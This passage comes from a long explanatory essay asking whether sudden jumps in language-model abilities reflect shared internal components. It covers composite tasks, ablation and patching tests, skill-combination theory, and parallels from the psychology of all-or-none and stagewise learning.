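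The paper's explanation is that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score without being able to do the task. Another reason may be that, under the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place. If two models learn five tasks in exactly opposite orders and both fail to learn the same five others, their rank correlation is still 0.72, because the same five tasks come last for both. Under the relative threshold this agreement mostly disappears, since a model always reaches 80% of its own best score unless that score is zero. Fourteen of the 38 composite tasks involve reversing a word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. Some of the 0.81 may therefore reflect which tasks the models failed to learn and not the order in which they learned the rest.

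### Wholes that come before their parts

In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases the composite came before one part, and in 3 it came before both. If a composite and its two parts came in random order, without ties, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times. So composites tend to follow their parts. However, the 54 cases include ties, which can easily occur when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. A composite is also usually harder than its parts, so it would tend to come later even if the model reused nothing from them.

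The 22 inversions contradict the strict form of the hypothesis, in which parts never come after the whole, but they don't necessarily show that a model completed a composite task without having one of its parts. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve giving a first letter. The simple version of that task asked for the first letter of a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites only required the first letter of a single word. A model could therefore have the component it needed for the composite and still fail the simple task.

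A model can also solve a composite task by a shortcut. One of the tasks is to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result, so that "Afghanistan" becomes "n". This is the same as giving the last letter of the original word, which a model can do without reversing anything. A model that fails a simple task may therefore still have what it needs for the composite, so success on the composite doesn't show that it has learned the simple task.

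### Predicting a learning curve from other tasks

The researchers also tested whether tasks with similar internal activity have similar learning curves. For each task, they averaged a model's activity at the last position of the prompt, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then left out one composite task and predicted its curve from the others:

predicted accuracy at step *t* = *w*₁*a*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*a*₂(*t*) + …,

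where *a*₁(*t*), *a*₂(*t*) and so on are the accuracies on the other tasks at that step. The weights depend only on how similar the tasks' average activity is, so they stay the same throughout training.

The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures whether they have the same shape. This is a lenient test for curves that mostly rise. If accuracy on one task goes 0, 0, 50, 100, 100% and on another 0, 50, 100, 100, 100%, the R² between them is 0.70, even though the second task is a checkpoint ahead.

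When the researchers predicted composite tasks from the simple tasks alone, the average R² across models fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, but the mean error in accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points, from about 11 to 24. The simple tasks predicted the shape of a composite task's curve fairly well but its level poorly. The paper calls this a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composite tasks have something in common that their parts lack. If so, this counts against the fifth premise, because a composite task requires more than its parts.

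The error could also be larger because leaving out the composites removes near-copies of the task being predicted. For example, the prediction for translating French into English capitals was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.99, but the tasks available for that prediction included translating Spanish into English capitals. The method also requires a model that can already do the task, so it can reconstruct learning curves but can't forecast an ability that no checkpoint has yet.

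### Difficulty and frequency

Models could learn tasks in the same order without building later abilities from earlier ones. They train on similar kinds of text, in which copied words are far more common than French translations written in capitals. In the quantization model, frequency alone produces a fixed order, and it largely determined whether Minniti and colleagues' networks learned parent or child problems first.

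Difficulty can also affect the order in which models learn tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. An expression such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) divides evenly into two small calculations, while *a* + (*b* × (*c* − *d*)) nests one calculation inside another. Models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones, and continued to struggle when the nested part was on the right. Both kinds of expression use the same arithmetic operations, so the order came from how the operations fit together.

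Earlier training can also make the same jump come much sooner, since the network then starts from different parameters. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logic before giving it about 100 billion tokens of English. The model reached 80% average accuracy on 17 of the tasks from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model without the logic training needed.

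### Having the parts but not the whole

The fifth premise also requires that a network that has learned all the components can do the larger task. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested this on 18 two-step tasks. For example, they asked models who wrote a book, what year that author was born, and, given only the book's title, what year its author was born. Among the questions where a model got both steps right separately, they measured the share where it got the combination wrong, which they call the compositionality gap.

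For Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap shrank from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. In the 3-billion-parameter version, how often the model could do both steps of a task did not correlate with how often it solved the combination. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These results show that a model can do both steps of a task separately and still fail to combine them, though the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

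Khandelwal and Pavlick then studied how the 3-billion-parameter model reaches its correct answers. They applied its output layer to the activity in its middle layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which words scored highest before the final layer. When the model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, no director's name appeared. The results differed even between "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double". Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared (*r*² = 0.22).

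The model tended to skip the intermediate answer when adding the same shift to every input's numerical representation came close to giving the representation of the right answer (*r*² = 0.65). Some tasks that look composite may therefore be single steps for the model. The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form, but a second way of reading the activity and an intervention on it supported the same conclusion. If a network finds the director's birth year directly, its ability to name directors contributes nothing to the task, however suddenly it acquired that ability.

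### Does reinforcement learning create skills or combine them?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an active debate about whether this teaches new strategies or mainly strengthens existing ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn new skills by composing old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that these models' learned ability to compose carried over to new settings.

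*OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on the two mathematical skills in each pair. Accuracy on each skill often exceeded 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results in programming, where reinforcement learning led models to combine skills they had almost never combined before. The paper suggests that programming tasks mostly require joining existing modules, while the mathematical problems require new steps of reasoning.

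Reinforcement learning also needs some successful attempts that it can reinforce. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four functions in sequence to a string, with the functions drawn from a list of 21. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A warm-up on examples of composition raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the tokens. So a score can stay near zero because a model hasn't learned to chain its operations, then jump once training includes examples of chaining.

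A rapid gain can also come from learning when to use an existing method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems modulo 11. Some problems gave the starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Both kinds can be solved by working forwards or backwards, but each method suits one kind better. They taught one version to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to use either method at random.

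Before reinforcement learning, all three versions solved about 80% of short problems. The two versions with one method each were almost always right on one kind of problem and right 55 to 65% of the time on the other. The third had both methods but often picked the wrong one. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the one-method versions levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the version with both quickly reached at least 95%, mainly by matching each problem to the right method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear. The gain depended on two components that the model already had, and nobody could have told from the original scores of about 80% which version had both.

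### A shared part can do different jobs

Ablation can test the fourth premise. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. A task's circuit consisted of the heads and MLPs that ranked among the 10% most important in at least half of its examples. Li and Subramani measured how much performance on each task fell when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated the circuits of the other five.

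Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both cases, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. With a second method for finding circuits, the average difference was 5.4 points. This is evidence that tasks share components, but only weak evidence that they share reusable concepts. Of the 17 parts that all six circuits shared in one Llama model, 14 were entire MLPs, each of which probably has many functions. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani compared the addition circuit with another task's circuit and ablated only the parts unique to addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

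Circuits of individual neurons gave the opposite result. They were specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task by about 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons. But most of the neurons changed from one example to the next, and only about 4% of those that mattered for a typical example recurred in at least half the examples. Whether a model seems to have shared components therefore depends on the size of the parts that researchers examine.

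A head shared by two tasks may do something different in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head can produce different outputs for different tasks. However, 73% of the heads it examined for a given task were shared by two ways of phrasing the prompt, and these heads produced the same outputs for both. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which studied models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt, found some evidence of broader sharing. Searches for heads involved in one kind of relation repeatedly found a general component that also affected others. In the algebra network of Todd and colleagues, the head that copied answers also suppressed the identity letter, so it supported two strategies by doing a different thing for each.

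### Cutting a narrow skill out of a network

If each skill had its own set of parts, researchers could keep those parts and discard the rest. Michaud and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. They removed the neurons that seemed least important for Python. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, the model recovered no better than one with neurons removed at random, so the method didn't find a separate set of neurons for Python.

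This is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding of specific neuron circuits, because Python is a broad domain that draws on many skills, and further training lets the remaining neurons perform the lost functions. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that a better way of choosing neurons might succeed.

They did separate skills in small parity networks by training a network further on one composite parity task, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards they could remove more neurons without the network failing at the task, and a little retraining no longer brought back the other family of subtasks. Further training can therefore separate skills that share neurons, but this does not show how the original network had organized them.

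### Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect that models get better at combinations of skills as they grow. It assumes a very large set of skills, and each piece of text requires *k* of them, drawn at random. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the text. Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on texts that require it, so it can take any value from 0 to 1.

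The main difficulty is that errors may be spread unevenly over skills. Arora and Goyal use the randomness of the draw to limit how concentrated the errors can be. Suppose each text requires eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Their theorem then guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most about 31% of the texts that require that skill.

The same argument extends to pairs of skills. If a larger model makes mistakes on only 5% of texts, and the texts are joined at random in twos, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text requires 16 skills, or eight pairs. These are the same numbers as before, with pairs in place of single skills, so the same guarantee holds for at least 80% of pairs. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, ten times the parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss. Each tenfold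 increase therefore doubles the number of skills that a model can handle together.

Most combinations of skills can't have appeared in a model's training text. With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion sets of four. If a model is competent at even a tenth of the sets of four, it must handle many that it was never trained on.

The conclusion assumes that skills occur in texts independently of one another, that errors on the questions closely track the model's excess loss, and that the scaling law continues to hold. In real text, skills are not always independent, since those needed for algebra often occur together. The proof also only places texts side by side, so the two skills in a pair can come from different texts, and a model can get both right without combining them.

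The theory also offers little support for the argument that sudden gains reveal the components a network has learned. It predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence", and it applies to any model with a low enough error rate, whatever its internal structure.

A different theory does produce jumps, but without new skills. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can do a task if links connect all the skills it requires, directly or through other skills. If links form at random among a large, fixed set of skills, standard graph theory gives these results for a task that requires five:

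| Average links per skill | Skills in the largest connected group | Chance that all five are in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | almost none | almost 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

Performance rises steeply as the number of links grows, even though the model has all five skills from the start. The rise is more gradual if a benchmark mixes tasks that need different kinds of skill.

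### Counting the components that remain

In the earlier algebra example, ten components and seven jumps left three components to learn, but that count is only reliable if the list of components is complete. The researchers chose the 53 simple tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* themselves, and they don't claim that these are the smallest units of what a model does. Arora and Goyal expect models to have discovered many skills that nobody has named, and researchers can't count a jump for a skill that no test isolates.

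Even if the list is complete, the network might have all ten components and fail to combine them, as happened with the models that knew a book's author and the author's year of birth. Combining could count as an eleventh component if a network learns to combine things in general, as the transfer to new settings in the work of Yuan and colleagues suggests. But the failures in *OMEGA* suggest that some combinations need their own training. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so there could be far more than three things left to learn.

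The list may also not be the only correct one. "Add 10, then double" gives the same answers as "double, then add 20", and a network could use either method or find the answer in one step. Looking inside the network may not show which it does. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

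Michaud and colleagues raise the more basic possibility that a model's general ability comes from a single algorithm instead of many task-specific circuits. In that case, it might not be meaningful to count missing components. Counting worked in the matrix task of Baherwani and colleagues, but the researchers knew the full list of rows in advance, and the network had nothing to combine.

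## Observations that separate the explanations

All the explanations in the earlier sections predict a jump, so another jump wouldn't help us choose between them. Their predictions differ when a researcher changes the score, repeats the training or alters the network. Suppose a network's score on task A jumps, and a researcher thinks the network has learned a component that it also uses in task B. The table gives each explanation's predictions for seven tests. "The part" is whatever the researcher has identified as the component, and the control is a task that shouldn't need it. "Same" means the prediction is the same as for a shared component, and "open" means either result is possible. Only the predictions in bold can help distinguish the other explanations from a shared component.

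| Cause of the jump on A | Continuous score | More seeds | New answer format | Dense checkpoints | Remove the part | Copy the part into an earlier checkpoint | Withhold examples of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared component | Jumps | Jumps, at varying times | Jumps | Jumps as the part forms | A and B fall, control doesn't | A and B improve | A still improves if B teaches the part |
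| Scoring | **Rises smoothly** | Same | Open | Open | Open | **Little change** | Open |
| Chance between seeds | Same | **Threshold moves** | Same | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Format | Same | Same | **No jump** | Same | **All tasks in that format fall** | **Gain in that format only** | Same |
| Training data | Same | Same | Open | **Jumps when the data arrive** | **A falls, B doesn't** | **A improves, B doesn't** | **No jump** |
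| One general ability | Open | Same | Same | **Slow rise** | **Control falls too** | **Little change** | Same |
| Arrival of a last component | Same | Same | Same | **Other parts form earlier** | Same | **Only the last part helps** | Open |

Changing the score, the seed or the answer format takes fairly little work, but each test rules out only one rival explanation. A jump that persists through all three could still come from the training data, from general ability or from the arrival of a last component. Patching can distinguish a shared component from every rival except chance. A failed patch is only weak evidence against a shared component, because the rest of the earlier network may be unable to use the copied activity even if the component did cause the jump.

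Several explanations can also be true at once. Exact-match scoring can make a rise steeper even when a real component caused it. Chance can determine the model size at which a jump appears without affecting what the successful networks learned, so most of the row for chance is open.

If tasks A and B share a component, training on B should teach the network part of what it needs for A, so A should improve even with few examples of its own. If a jump in performance came from training text that resembled the test, removing that text should remove the jump. But Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorize more of what remained. A fair comparison therefore needs a second network trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed.

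### Removing a component across tasks

The strongest test of sharing combines a prediction with an ablation:

1. Find the component using task A alone.
2. Write down which other tasks should need it and which should not.
3. Choose controls that the intact network finds as hard as the predicted tasks, with the same answer format and similar length.
4. Remove the component and test every task on new questions.
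5. Repeat the test with other parts of the same size.
6. Measure the component at checkpoints before and after the jump, and patch it into the earlier ones.

The first five steps test whether the tasks share a component, and the last tests whether that component caused the jump.

For example, a researcher might look for carrying in three-digit addition and predict that two-digit multiplication also needs it, while sorting numbers does not. Here are some invented results:

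| Task | Accuracy before | After removing the carry heads | After removing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-digit addition (task A) | 90% | 30% | 87% |
| Two-digit multiplication (task B) | 80% | 35% | 77% |
| Sorting numbers (control) | 80% | 75% | 77% |

Barez and colleagues recommend measuring *necessity*, the share of performance lost when the component is removed. It is 1 − 35/80, or 56%, for multiplication and 6% for sorting. They define *specificity* as the effect on one task divided by the sum of the effects on that task and the controls, which is 45 / (45 + 5), or 90%, for multiplication. But specificity depends on the number of controls. With nine controls that each lost 5 points, it would be only 50%, although the component would be no less specific to multiplication.

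Control tasks have to be as hard as the task being tested, because otherwise general damage can look specific. Suppose an ablation lowers the network's general ability (*q* in the formula from item response theory) by 0.5 and does nothing else. The network's score might fall from 80% to 35% on the task being tested, but only from 99% to 93% on an easier control. This looks like the removal of a component that only the first task needs.

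Answering the questions also has to require the component. In the algebra experiment by Todd and colleagues, the network could answer about 90% of ordinary questions by copying when it saw 200 facts, and about 45% when it saw 50. Removing a part that the network needs for another strategy might therefore barely change its score on ordinary questions. When Todd and colleagues tested the other strategies, they left out any facts that would have let the network copy the answer.

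A researcher who predicts which tasks the network will do worse on can be clearly wrong. If 4 of 12 tasks are supposed to need the component, someone picking 4 at random would have a 1 in 495 chance of naming the right ones. That figure overstates the evidence if the four tasks are closely related, since almost any damage to arithmetic would hurt four arithmetic tasks. A better set of predictions would include a task outside ordinary arithmetic that also needs carrying, such as adding times in hours and minutes, and use an arithmetic task that needs no carrying as a control.

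### Backups, general damage and lucky searches

A component may have a backup. If either of two heads can signal that a carry is due, removing one does not hurt performance, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so even a circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour often fails strict tests of necessity. Removing parts in groups helps. Inserting a false signal instead of deleting the true one also helps, because a backup that acts only when the main head gives no signal may not correct a false one.

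Removing a component can also damage processing that almost every task needs. Comparing the result with the removal of random components doesn't fully rule this out, since most components matter little and removing any important one does more harm. A better check is to find a second component that sorting should need and multiplication should not. If removing the carry heads hurts multiplication more than sorting, and removing the second component does the reverse, a simple loss of general ability can't explain both results, because it would hurt the more fragile task more in both cases.

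A researcher can also test many candidate components until one fits by chance. Testing 20 candidates on 10 tasks gives 200 comparisons. If 5% of comparisons show an effect by chance, about 10 will look like discoveries. Barez and colleagues criticize research on the insides of networks for often reporting selected examples and leaving out failures. Baherwani and colleagues did not select heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, which would have prevented part of this problem. The number of candidates would still matter, because a researcher who tries enough of them will eventually find one that also passes on new prompts by luck.

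### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much such tests should change a researcher's mind. It starts with four explanations, each with a probability of 25%, and assumes that the three observations are independent given the true explanation. The rows marked "chance" show how likely each observation would be under each explanation.

| | Shared component | Format | General ability | Scoring |
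| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that a continuous score also jumps | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Probability after seeing this | 46% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| Chance that the jump survives a new format | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability after seeing this | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Chance that removal hurts B but spares the control | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
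| Probability after seeing this | 89% | 6% | 5% | below 1% |

An explanation's updated probability is its previous probability times the chance of the observation under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products for all four explanations. For the shared component, the product after the first observation is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The sum is 0.4375, so the updated probability is 0.2 / 0.4375, or about 46%.

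The result with the continuous score nearly rules out the scoring explanation, and the result with the new format nearly rules out the format explanation. The new-format result makes the general-ability explanation more likely, because that explanation also predicts that the jump will survive the change. Only the removal test counts strongly against general ability.

The format explanation has a chance of 0.5 in the removal test because A and B might share an answer format that the control lacks. If the control used the same format, that chance might be 0.1, and the shared-component explanation would end up with a probability of 93%.

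The final figure depends heavily on the assumptions. A sceptic who gave the shared component a starting probability of only 5%, and divided the rest equally among the other explanations, would end at 56%. If the second observation followed from the first, it would add no evidence, and the original 25% would rise to only 63%.

Which explanations are on the list matters even more. A fifth possibility is that A and B share a component that formed long before the jump, and the jump came from a different part that formed last. This explanation could predict all three observations just as well. If all five explanations started at 20%, this one and the one in which the shared component formed at the jump would each end at 47%. Patching or measurements at earlier checkpoints could separate them, but more removal tests on the finished network would not.

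### All-or-none learning in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar problem. When a group of people or animals learns a task, its average score usually rises smoothly. This could happen because every learner improves gradually, or because each learns in a single step at a different time. William Estes warned in 1956 that the shape of an averaged curve does not by itself reveal the shape of the individual curves.

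Bower, in *Application of model to PA learning* (1961), gave the all-or-none view a precise form. "PA" stands for paired associates, such as a word and a number that a person has to remember together. In Bower's model, a person either has or hasn't learned a pair, and learns it with a fixed probability *c* on each trial. If guessing succeeds with probability *g*, the average score on trial *n* is

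1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With two possible answers and *c* = 0.2, this gives 50%, 60%, 68%, 74% and 80% on the first five trials. But a gradual model, in which the chance of an error on every pair falls by a fifth after each trial, gives exactly the same curve.

The two models predict different accuracy on the trials before a person's last error on a pair. For pairs that the person will get wrong again after trial 5, the all-or-none model predicts 50% accuracy at trial 5, because the person hasn't learned any of them yet. The gradual model predicts 80% if errors on different trials are independent.

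Early experiments found considerable support for the all-or-none model of learning. *Component learning* (1964) reports that when people learned to sort objects into two categories, their accuracy stayed at chance (50%) until they solved the problem. *A fundamental property of all-or-none models* (1963) tested the model on seven data sets, which covered children learning concepts, adults learning pairs or probabilities, and rats in a maze. The results gave the model substantial support, but some curves for responses before the last error were not flat.

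The same method would work for a network tested at many checkpoints. A researcher could align each question's curve at its last wrong answer and check whether the score was already improving before then. The step at that point would not show that learning was sudden, because by definition there are no errors after the last one. A flat stretch before the step would be evidence of a sudden gain, but even that can hide steady growth, as it does in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

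Psychologists also tried to explain complex learning as a series or combination of all-or-none steps. Bjork (1968) argued that a single step obviously can't explain anything more complex than conditioning or simple association, but that people's learning of complicated sequences could be analysed into several all-or-none processes. These processes can run one after another or at the same time, and this flexibility makes the idea hard to refute, as it does with the quantization model.

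### Signs of a true stage transition

A related debate concerned Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. A standard example is conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change the amount. In *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), van der Maas and Molenaar used catastrophe theory to derive tests of whether the transition between stages is discontinuous. Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions can produce abrupt changes in behaviour.

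Their model has a behaviour *X*, such as a test score, and two conditions *a* and *b*. The behaviour settles where

*X*³ − *aX* − *b* = 0.

If *a* = 3 and *b* lies between −2 and 2, there are three solutions. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is unstable. As *b* slowly rises, the system stays at the low solution until *b* reaches 2, where *X* jumps from −1 to 2. If *b* then falls, the system stays at the high solution until *b* reaches −2, where *X* drops from 1 to −2. This difference between the way up and the way down is called hysteresis, and a curve that is merely steep doesn't show it, because *X* follows the same path in both directions.

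*Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1995) lists eight signs of a discontinuous transition, including hysteresis, a sudden jump, two clusters of scores, an empty region between the clusters, unusually variable behaviour near the transition, and slow recovery from disturbances. Van der Maas and Molenaar regard the jump and the two clusters as necessary but not sufficient, because a rapid continuous change can produce both. Such a change could also have produced the bimodal results that Zhao and colleagues found across seeds.

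Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for the jump itself by testing 101 children on classroom computers in 11 sessions over seven months. Of the 31 children who used both correct and incorrect strategies, 24 improved sharply from one session to the next, about three weeks later. When the researchers lined up these children's scores at the moment of improvement, a simple step explained more of the variation than a complicated smooth curve. This alignment makes a step more likely to appear, but it doesn't explain why the scores were so flat on either side. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that rapid continuous learning between sessions could produce the same data. However, one child went from consistently wrong to consistently right answers during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session.

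Researchers also looked for hysteresis in 65 children by rolling a ball of clay into a longer and longer sausage, then shortening it again, while asking the children whether its weight had changed. They found too few cases of hysteresis to draw a firm conclusion.

### The same tests on neural networks

In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) applied tests from catastrophe theory to a parallel distributed processing (PDP) network, an early kind of neural network. The network predicted which side of a balance scale would go down. Young children often consider only the number of weights on each side, and later also consider distance from the centre when the weights are equal. They found no evidence of a stage transition in the network and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the evidence of one found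 in children. In a second simulation, the networks seemed to learn links between stimuli and responses instead of rules.

Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), reached a different result after adding random noise to the network and letting it adjust its attention during the test in response to its own answers. The network then showed four of the signs: two clusters, a sparsely filled region between them, sudden jumps and hysteresis. Its sensitivity to distance still changed through small, continuous adjustments.

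Schapiro and McClelland compared the network with an earlier experiment on 314 children aged 6 to 10. In a series of questions where the difference in distance grew and then shrank, 7 children (2.2%) showed hysteresis and 26 (8.3%) showed a sudden jump. But 9 children also showed a sudden jump in a control series where only the shade of the weights changed. The network showed hysteresis in 34 of 1,680 test sessions (2.0%), usually with a small difference between the way up and the way down. They conclude that these signs don't require a discontinuous change, although they accept that a few children may have switched abruptly from one rule to another.

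The earlier failure to find hysteresis is also weaker evidence than it seems. A network with fixed parameters and no record of earlier questions gives the same answer to a question, apart from noise, whether the series is rising or falling, so it can't show hysteresis in such a test however it learned the task. A language model can, because earlier questions and answers remain in its prompt, but that hysteresis would show how the prompt affects the model, not whether the model learned in stages.

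A researcher could test learning for hysteresis by slowly raising the share of sums in a network's training data and then lowering it. Suppose the network begins to add correctly when sums make up 6% of the data, but loses the ability only when they fall below 2%. This would suggest two stable states, provided that the researcher trained the network at each share until its score settled. Otherwise, the network might just be slow to forget. Even genuine hysteresis would not identify the component responsible or show that other tasks use it.

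Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) discuss another objection to treating activity inside a network as evidence of a new concept, which is that the network may have learned only associations that depend on the examples it saw. A jump with every sign of a stage transition could therefore still come from a component that isn't conceptual.

### Tests on frontier models

Most of these tests require a level of access to frontier models (the most capable at a given time) that outsiders don't usually have. Someone who can only send questions to a model can still rewrite them in a new format and compare tasks with controls. They can also get a more sensitive score without token probabilities by asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's answers. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, 1,000 attempts will usually produce between 11 and 29 correct answers. This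 can reveal gradual progress that a single attempt would miss, but it can't show why one release is better than the last.

If a model's parameters are public, outsiders can also remove parts of the model, patch activity between prompts and run the cross-task test. Without checkpoints from training, they can establish that two tasks share a component but not when it formed. They can also train the model further. Barez and colleagues describe a method that measures how much extra training on a task helps weaker models acquire an ability. The method used only small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models that used up to four times as much computation. Such a forecast can be useful, but it doesn't identify which internal part will change.

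Withholding data requires training a new model, which is possible at moderate sizes. Barez and colleagues cite a project that trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to dangerous biology. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. A similar experiment could withhold one task and test whether training on another still teaches the proposed component. But filtering can't guarantee a clean comparison, because reworded examples of the withheld task are hard to find.

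If a jump occurs between two checkpoints, developers can restart their own model's training from the earlier one and save copies more often, without repeating the whole run. For a run as long as Pythia's, repeating the 1,000 steps between checkpoints would take about 0.7% of the original training. They could also start several branches from the same point, changing the order of the data in one and leaving out examples of task A in another. Restarting requires that they saved the internal state of the training procedure along with the parameters.

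Branches can also test predictions made in advance. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour comes from studies whose researchers already knew the outcome. A developer could instead measure a component during training, predict which tasks will improve next, and continue the run. However, branches can't replace full runs with different seeds, because they all share the same starting weights and early training. If a lucky start made the jump possible, the jump would probably appear in every branch.
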